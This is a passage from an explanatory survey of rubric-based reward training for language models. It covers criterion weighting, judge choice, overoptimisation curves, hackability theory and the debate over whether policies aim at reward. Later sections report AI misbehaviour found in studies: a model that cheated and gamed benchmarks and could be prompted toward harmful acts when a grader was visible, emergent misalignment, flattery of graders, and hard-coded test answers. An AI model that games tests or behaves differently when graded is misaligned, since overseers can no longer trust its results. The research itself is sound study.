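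The last row of the table depends on how much the criteria overlap. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability that the rubric picks the wrong answer. For m criteria that are equally informative and equally weighted, it is

exp( −(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

Here μ is how strongly each criterion's verdict leans toward the better answer, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If the errors are independent, the last factor is m, and every new criterion helps as much as the one before. If ρ is 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones and twenty to 3.0, and adding more never raises this above 3.3. Splitting criteria into finer pieces soon stops helping unless the new pieces measure something different.

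The method therefore reduces the weight of criteria that correlate with each other. It estimates their covariance matrix Σ from the judge's marks, which requires no human labels, and sets the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have the same variance, two of them correlate at 0.8 and the third is independent. The weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the correlated pair counts for 1.5 instead of 2. On JudgeBench, adjusting the weights improves the result by about twelve of 350 pairs, which could easily be luck. The 2.5-point improvement on PPE is better evidence because it covers about 10,200 pairs.

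### From marks to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another study from Scale AI, give a general formula for the reward. Criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

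R = [ Σ_(w_k > 0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k < 0) |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|

An answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it and a negative criterion's weight by avoiding the fault it describes. Dividing the earned weight by the total weight of all criteria keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

Say the rubric for the patient with chest pain has four criteria:

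- +5: tells the patient when to call an ambulance;
- +3: asks about the symptom that changes the urgency;
- +2: uses plain language;
- −4: makes a false claim.

Answer A tells the patient when to call an ambulance, uses plain language and makes no false claims, but it doesn't ask about the symptom. It earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. Answer B meets all three positive criteria but makes a false claim, so it earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of 14 points, a reward of 0.71.

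A wins because B loses 4 points for the false claim, while A loses 3 for the missing question. If the false claim had a weight of −2, B would win by 10/12 to 9/12. The person or model that sets the weights therefore determines, perhaps inadvertently, how much useful content can make up for a falsehood.

The formula gives an empty answer 4 of 14 points, since it makes no false claims. HealthBench instead subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the highest possible total, which gives A 7/10 and B 6/10. One score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either, and the 4 points for an empty answer have no effect.

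A developer can also reword a negative criterion as a positive one, such as "makes no false claim" with a weight of +4, and get the same reward. But the wording has to match the sign of the weight. In a chemistry rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print, the pitfall (their term for a negative criterion) is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a good answer meets it. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a bad answer meets it. Both have a weight of −1. When Gunjal and colleagues sum the criteria in training, they give all pitfalls a weight of +0.9, assuming that each one describes good behaviour. Taken literally, the bicarbonate pitfall would then reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

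Mismatches like this may be one reason pitfalls have helped so little. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without them. They think this is because a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. Li and colleagues found that including negative criteria lowered their HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which grades negative criteria less accurately, and their final rubrics have only positive weights. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics from the same collection, so their data contain no negative weights either.

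Without the negative criterion in the chest-pain rubric, A would score 7/10 and B would score 10/10. B would lose no points for the false claim, and training would make answers like B more likely.

### Adding up the marks or asking for one score

The judge can read the answer and the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of marking each criterion separately. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods on medical and science questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the overall score worked better. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune, although in a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubric did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them).

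A judge that gives an overall score can consider things the rubric omits. If an answer makes a false claim that no criterion covers, the judge can still lower its score. But overall scoring also leaves more room for the judge's general biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, which separate yes-or-no questions are supposed to limit. Separate marks are also easier to inspect. If the answer gets 14 out of 14, a developer can see that the judge missed the false claim, whereas an overall score of 9 out of 10 could have many explanations.

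Marking each criterion in its own call takes many more calls than asking for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so separate marking takes an average of 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one call returns a mark for every criterion and a program adds up the marks. This takes as few calls as the overall score and keeps the individual marks, but the judge has to consider every criterion at once.

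### What rubric training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues also compared several kinds of training on HealthBench itself. They trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on another 1,000. They trained all the rubric policies in the table on the judge's overall score.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
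| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best policy trained with a rubric scored 12 points higher than the policy whose judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Showing the judge only a reference answer provided 7.8 of those points, and a rubric that a model wrote without a reference did no better than that. The ability of the model writing the rubric mattered less. Rubrics written by six different models, all without references, led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Much of a rubric's value seems to come from passing an expert's knowledge to a judge that lacks it.

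Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and as the grader for their main HealthBench results, so any answers that fool it would raise both the reward and the test score. The gaps between policies in that comparison are somewhat more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because all the policies trained against the same judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions whose grading depends very little on a judge, training with rubrics beat training on the score the judge gives without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms, or a few percentage points.

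Li and colleagues report larger gains on tests with checkable results. Their policy, Qwen3-14B, rose from 38.8 to 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond and from 49.5 to 92.6 on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as those on length and format. Qwen's own post-trained version of the model, with its reasoning mode off, scored 51.1 and 85.6. Part of the gain came before training with rubric rewards, when the policy learned to imitate 30,000 high-scoring answers by GPT-5.1, which raised its scores to 45.8 and 80.0.

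On HealthBench, the same policy scored 69.3, compared with a published 67.2 for GPT-5. A model this small is unlikely to give better medical advice than GPT-5. The policy had trained on roughly 30,000 medical prompts with long rubrics, so its high score may mainly show that it learned to write answers that satisfy rubrics. In creative writing, reinforcement learning alone raised the untrained model to only 62.9, less than the 66.9 it reached by imitation.

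Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with other graders more directly. They produced checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and had Qwen2.5-72B score pairs of answers on each checklist item, averaging 25 sampled scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the letter R appears three times, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

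Training with checklists raised the policy's average on IFEval from 77.3 to 78.6. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered it to 75.2, and using either of two leading reward models lowered it to 76.0. On InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, but one of the reward models raised it to 83.5. The other reward model produced much better results than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks, so the title's claim that they are better holds more for consistency than for the size of the gains.

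Shen and colleagues measured their largest gains only with the judge used in training. With recursive decomposition, the reward rose during training by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave these rewards, and it scored each policy on the rubrics that policy was trained with. The percentage rise also depends on the starting reward. If the maximum is 1, a policy that starts at 0.3 can improve by 160%, to 0.78, but one that starts at 0.7 can improve by at most 43%. Harder criteria lower the starting reward, so they make the rise look bigger even if the answers improve equally.

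The gains were much smaller on BiGGen Bench, a separate test in which a language model grades answers against criteria for each prompt. Qwen3-4B went from 77.9 to 82.8 with recursive decomposition, and to 79.2 with ordinary model-written rubrics. Llama went from 67.0 to 71.1 with recursive decomposition, and to 66.9 with ordinary rubrics.

### Asking human experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and had people evaluate the result. Testing a plan by carrying it out would take months, so the study used published papers as a source of expertise. A language model read each paper and extracted a research goal, a reference plan and a rubric of features that a good plan needs. After filtering, each rubric had ten items.

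A frozen copy of the untrained policy acted as the judge. It saw the rubric and the reference plan, which the policy did not, so grading was easier than writing. For each rubric item, the judge listed any of seven general faults it found in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, an overlooked flaw or unnecessary cost. An item counted only if the judge listed no faults. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or did not follow the required format.

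The specific items and the general guidelines both improved the score. In a test with a smaller policy and Claude 4 Sonnet as the grader, the full method scored 29.7%, compared with 20.9% without the specific items and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the policy to imitate the reference plans lowered its score from 12.0% to 3.4%.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans written by the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan in 31 pairs and the original model's in two. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

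The experts did not prefer the new plans on every criterion. The trained model won only 44% of comparisons on how clear the plan was to execute and 36% on feasibility. During training, the judge had rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less efficient. The experts' judgments on feasibility support Claude's ratings. The rubric rewarded thoroughness and the judge was poor at recognising needless complexity, so the plans became more complicated.

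Goel and colleagues evaluated the model from training step 100. From about step 120, the training judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer kept pace, so the experts' approval may not apply to a model trained for longer. For medicine and other sciences, they relied on a panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and reported relative gains of 12–22%. The panel agreed only modestly with the experts on machine-learning plans (Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

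### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

All of these studies used a rubric writer that had not been trained for the task. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer too. Its system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. One reads a prompt and writes a rubric. The other reads the prompt, the rubric and two answers, discusses each criterion and picks the better answer. The training data are pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one.

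The rubric writer and the judge first learn by imitating examples, and then take turns at reinforcement learning with GRPO, each staying fixed while the other trains. The judge trains first, earning a point for picking the preferred answer, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion in the required format. The writer then trains, earning a point when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

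If the rubric writer and the judge were trained at the same time, neither would get a clear signal. A good rubric could earn no reward because the judge misread it, and the judge could lose reward because the rubric was bad. Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the writer's updates are noisier than the judge's because they depend on which rubric the writer samples as well as on the judge's verdict. The judge is therefore trained first in each round.

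To train a policy by reinforcement learning, the system uses a judge to compare each sampled answer with the answer the policy gives when it always chooses its most likely next token. It calls the judge twice per sampled answer, once for each order of the pair. The reward is 1 if the sampled answer wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it never wins.

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% across nine benchmarks for judges, and better policies than those trained with earlier judges. Because the writer sees only the prompt, it can't write a rubric that describes the winning answer, but it can still learn the raters' general biases. If raters tend to prefer long answers, a criterion such as "explores the topic in depth" will lead the judge to the preferred answer more often, and the writer will be rewarded for including it. The rubric would then pass on a preference for length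 while looking like a reasonable standard.

### Rubric graders in current use

Developers now use rubrics alongside checkers. Li and colleagues let a program mark criteria such as word counts and leave the rest to a language model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a June 2026 survey, describes a study in which policies trained with checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones did better than policies trained with either alone. The survey also covers rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps, which a checker would miss if the final answer was right. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with both checkable and rubric rewards.

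GPT-OSS-120B has become a common choice of judge. Shen and colleagues used it, and Li and colleagues chose it after trying four judges. In their comparison, policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.3 on HealthBench, and those trained against a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 62.3. Policies trained against GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.2 and those trained against a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.4, but the Qwen model was several times slower. In a separate check on 940 criteria, the 30-billion-parameter judge agreed with human marks nearly as well as the larger judges did, so a developer who relied on that check alone might have chosen the smaller judge and trained a worse policy.

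Some of these runs also drop the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. Li and colleagues train without it, as do Goel and colleagues, whose smaller policy scored 29.7% without the penalty and 23.3% with it. Shen and colleagues keep a very weak penalty (β = 0.001).

Developers still use weaker judges partly because of cost. With eight answers per prompt and 30 criteria per rubric, a judge must give 240 separate marks for every prompt. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as one reason cheap judges remain common in rubric training.

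## Why optimising a score can leave answers no better

A judge that grades most answers correctly can still be a poor choice to train against, especially if its mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

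Here r_true is the answer's true quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. A real judge has many biases at once, such as a preference for long answers or a flattering tone, and nobody can observe r_true directly. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that raises the average of B while the average of r_true stays flat or falls.

Random noise in a judge's scores mainly slows training. If the judge's error is unrelated to what is in the answer, it favours any given feature about as often as it penalises it, and over many answers the errors cancel. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which noise inflates. Suppose true quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, so real differences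 in quality count for roughly a third of what they would with a perfect judge. The policy can still learn from them, but it needs many more answers.

A consistent bias in the grader doesn't average out over many prompts as random errors do. Suppose a flattering opening adds 0.05 to the score, and everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a group of eight answers, four of which open with flattery, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, which is large enough to hide the bias. Over 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, the standard error drops to about 0.0045, and the bias is eleven times as large. Training doesn't calculate this comparison, but its updates have much the same effect, because the policy uses many of the same weights to write a flattering opening on every prompt. By contrast, a judge's mistake about the dose of one drug can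 only affect prompts about that drug.

Noise in a judge's scores can still do harm. Some judges always give the same text the same score. If such a judge overrates an answer, the policy can learn to give that answer when the prompt recurs often enough in training, even though the error may look random next to the judge's errors on other prompts.

### Four equally good answers

Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers to a prompt. The judge gives three of them 0.6 and the last one 0.7, only because of its flattering tone. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.0433, so:

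- each plain answer has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.625) / 0.0433, or about −0.58;
- the flattering answer has an advantage of (0.7 − 0.625) / 0.0433, or about +1.73.

These are the same advantages as for 17 × 24, where three answers were wrong and one was right. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bias that adds a tenth of a point to the score pushes the policy as hard as a correct answer that adds a whole point. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the flattering answer's advantage would be 0.075, compared with 0.75 for the correct product.

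The same bias matters less when the answers differ in quality. Suppose the true qualities are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and the judge again adds 0.1 to the last answer for its flattering tone. The advantages are now −1.52, −0.17, +1.18 and +0.51. The best answer has the largest advantage, but the last answer's would be 0 with an unbiased judge.

This may be one reason why hacking often appears late in a run. At the start, some of the policy's answers to a prompt are much better than others. Later, the policy avoids most of the mistakes that the rubric covers, so its answers get nearly the same score. The small differences that remain are more likely to come from the grader's bias, and GRPO scales them up so that they count as much as the large early ones. Yu and colleagues drop prompts whose rewards are all close together, which should remove some of these groups of answers.

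### How the true score rises and falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study, measured how this happens when a policy trains against a scalar reward model.

Asking people to rate the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score as the truth and called it the gold score. They used this score to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

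They optimised either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. The reinforcement learning used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, mostly without a KL penalty. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000.

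With the original policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The constant α determines how fast R rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/4β. The score returns to zero when d is twice as large, at α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises to 1 at d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3, and is back to zero at d = 4, where the answers score no better than they did before optimisation. Reaching the peak takes about 147 answers per prompt, but getting back to zero would take about 24 million, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

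For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With the same α and β, the peak would be at d = 20 and the return to zero at d = 55. These larger distances don't make reinforcement learning safer, because it covers distance much faster. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

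Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since those trained on fewer did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it didn't overoptimise any faster than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

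The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. At a given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty got a higher score from the small reward model, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers who drop the penalty, as Li and colleagues and Goel and colleagues did, lose little as long as they stop training in time.

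### Why random noise can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's only fault were noise. Suppose its score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among answers whose score is one point higher, the true quality is higher on average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is a real improvement in quality. If the noise has nine times as much variance, a tenth of the gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so choosing higher-scoring answers should always improve true quality on average, however slowly, but the gold score in the experiments fell.

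Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They associate these failures on unfamiliar answers with β, which causes the fall, and noise with a smaller α, which slows the rise.

The experiment leaves out part of the problem. It uses the gold model's score as the measure of quality, so it can't detect where that score differs from what people want. A small reward model may also share the gold model's mistakes. And the policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

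### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answer quality also rises and then falls under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm. Correcting the training objective for length did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

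Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

The gain rises in proportion to d, which equals √K, until K reaches about log M. Moving further from the original policy adds nothing further. This limit rises very slowly with data. Ignoring constants, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from d = 3.2 to d = 3.6, which could increase the gain by 11%. Ten times the data therefore justifies only slightly longer training.

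Aouad and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. They also tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. Random mistakes in the labels changed the formula's constants but not its form, which is consistent with noise mostly slowing learning. However, label errors in their model are purely random. If the people or models supplying the labels share a bias, extra comparisons will teach the reward model that bias more precisely.

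It isn't clear how far these numbers apply to a judge with a rubric. Such a judge may not have been trained on comparisons, in which case the formula has no value for M. The pattern does seem to recur, since the training judge's scores and Claude's also diverged late in the research-plan experiment.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

These curves would be irrelevant for a grader that no amount of training could exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a grader can exist. It defines a proxy reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

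Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can't choose rooms at random. A plan that scores higher on this proxy gains at least one point from the counted rooms and loses at most one from the kitchen, so its true total can't be lower. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true total.

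The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Their average proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, but their average true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Suppose the available policies include some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities, and that neither the proxy nor the true reward is the same for all the policies. Then the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases fastest in one direction in the space of those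 frequencies. Unless that direction is the same for the proxy and the true reward, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where rewards depend only on the current situation and action. Text generation with a length limit fits this if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, because these also include the small policy changes used in the proof. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. A developer would still have to find such a proxy, and a given rubric is unlikely to be one.

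The theorem is less relevant to actual training than it may seem. It shows that a policy can change in a way that raises its score and makes its answers worse, but not that training will cause such a change. It also sets no limit on how much the policy can improve before that happens. The definition also counts harmless cases. A judge is hackable if it underrates a single excellent answer, even if training against that judge is unlikely to produce the answer. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone relies on it.

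### When a flawed grader still helps

Most graders are hackable by this definition, but training against many of them has still improved the policy. A developer needs to know how long the improvement will continue.

Imagine an idealised update that makes each answer slightly more likely in proportion to its score. The average true quality then changes in proportion to the covariance between score and quality, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. With a score made up of quality, bias and independent noise, that covariance is

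Var(r_true) + Cov(B, r_true)

The noise drops out. If the bias is unrelated to quality, the second term is zero and training helps as long as some answers are better than others. If the bias favours worse answers, the second term is negative, and training helps only if the first term is larger in magnitude.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the policy's answers, the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. The variance of quality plus its covariance with the bias is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, so quality rises. Later in the run, the answers have become more alike, and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.04. If the bias's standard deviation and the correlation are unchanged, the sum is now 0.0016 − 0.002 = −0.0004, so quality falls.

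Whether a decline from the peak counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the original policy, and the optimised policy to have a lower true reward than the original. The best-of-n example does not meet this definition at d = 3, because a score of 0.75 is still better than no optimisation, even though quality has been falling since d = 2. A developer deciding whether to release the policy may care most about the comparison with the original, while one deciding when to stop training should care about the peak.

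A flawed grader is most likely to help under these conditions:

- The policy's answers to a prompt differ more in real quality than in whatever the grader is biased about.
- The grader's mistakes vary from prompt to prompt, so no single habit earns undeserved points everywhere.
- The policy seldom produces the exploit. Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in the judge for each of two sets of tasks. In two of the eight runs the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely wrote that way on those tasks.
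- The grader is reliable on its highest-scoring answers, since training makes those more common.
- Training stops before quality starts to fall, which requires some measure of quality other than the training score.

The first condition tends to weaken as training succeeds, so a short successful run is poor evidence that a longer one will also succeed.

### Does the policy aim at the grade?

The problems described so far can arise even if the policy has no representation of a grader. It may flatter out of habit, for example, because flattering answers scored well in training.

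In a July 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not by default produce "reward optimizers". He uses the term for agents that, given a choice between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without the reward, reliably choose the reward. He reasoned that reward reinforces whatever behaviour came before it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, a family that includes PPO and GRPO.

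*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It scored perfectly in training, but its goal was neither the coin nor the reward. Højmark and colleagues try to measure reward-seeking in language models by giving them contrasting beliefs. If the beliefs are about what earns reward, a model that seeks reward should behave differently under each, while a model with a fixed habit should not.

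In later posts in 2022, Turner criticised a design he called grader optimisation, in which one part of an AI system proposes plans and aims for the highest evaluation from another part, the grader. Suppose the developers want diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield. The system then has a reason to look for plans that make the grader overestimate. The more plans it can search, the more likely it is to find one, so the grader would need to be right about every plan the system could find. An agent that wanted diamonds could also misjudge a plan, but it would have a reason to avoid doing so. Turner concluded that developers should not build agents that care about evaluations, and that an agent's values could be imperfect without causing disaster.

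Critics in the discussion replied that the same difficulty arises when developers try to give an agent the right values. If developers mistakenly reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them as hard as a grader-optimising agent pursues high evaluations. The critics also argued that a grader need not be perfect, only good enough that the agent it grades can't find its errors. Turner's defenders answered that the critics had confused what an agent is trying to do with how training gives it that aim. Turner had not argued against using a grader in training.

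The critics' point about mistaken rewards matters for a policy trained against a rubric whichever side is right about agents, because the four-answer example produces flattery whether or not the policy wants a high score. The policy's aims matter for what it does outside training. A policy that flatters from habit will probably flatter users too, while one that aims at the grade may behave differently when it believes it is being graded.

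Turner has since said he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still distinguishes it from finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, which he thinks accounts for nearly all the observed cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. It also warns against concentrating on models motivated by reward itself, because similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

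### A model trained on faulty tasks

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and reported the results in August 2026. Many tasks of this kind are malformed or impossible, so cheating can be the only way to earn the reward. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of recorded cases.

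On conduct tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when urged to. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and putting a grader where the model could see it.

Hacker Opus misbehaved mostly when it was given the cue that had accompanied the bad behaviour in training. By contrast, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in 2025, it began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for instance by advising a bored user to try expired medicines. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

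The result fits equally well with a model that has high grades as a goal and pursues them when it detects a grader, and with a model that has learned one set of habits for graded tasks and another for everything else. Turner's definition would require a further test, in which the model must choose between finishing a task and being rewarded for it. The finding also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use, because programmers often ask an agent to work in a folder containing a test suite, which may look very much like a grader.

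It is also uncertain whether the finding carries over from automatically graded tasks to learned graders. John Schulman, one of the three researchers who measured the curves, commented on a related essay about how models behave when they are being graded. According to Astral Codex Ten's tentative account of his position, he distinguishes tasks with automated graders, which a model can hack, from tasks graded by rubric, where it can only flatter or otherwise sway the grader. He reportedly thinks models correctly see people as more like the rubric graders, and so misbehave toward them more subtly.

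The pseudonymous essayist Nostalgebraist suspects that models use elaborate schemes to win a benchmark only in benchmark-like settings, but carry reflexes such as a clickbait style into ordinary use. A user can repeatedly ask a model to drop the style and still get it. These impressions come from everyday use rather than experiments, but they suggest that habits learned from a biased judge could spread further than the cheating Anthropic observed. Flattery, for example, works on judges and users in much the same way, and a model can produce it without any sign that it is being graded.

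## When the judge credits what the answer does not contain

A judge makes an error when it credits an answer with something that isn't there, such as a correct result or required advice. These errors are easiest to count in mathematics, where responses can be checked against a reference answer.

### A more accurate judge and a worse policy

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared checkers and judges on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people did the same for a sample of 1,000, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

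Three widely used checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the right ones. One checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. Checkers rejected more right answers when a stronger model had written them. On general science questions, the best of the three accepted only 58% of the right answers.

A language model can usually recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same, so Huang and colleagues had a checker grade answers first and sent the ones it rejected to a language model judge. This recovers many right answers, but it doesn't protect against a judge that accepts wrong ones, because nearly every wrong answer reaches the judge too.

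Their judge was a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Of the correct responses that the checker had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recognised 62%, up from 49%. When it accepted a response, the response was correct 73% of the time, up from 68%.

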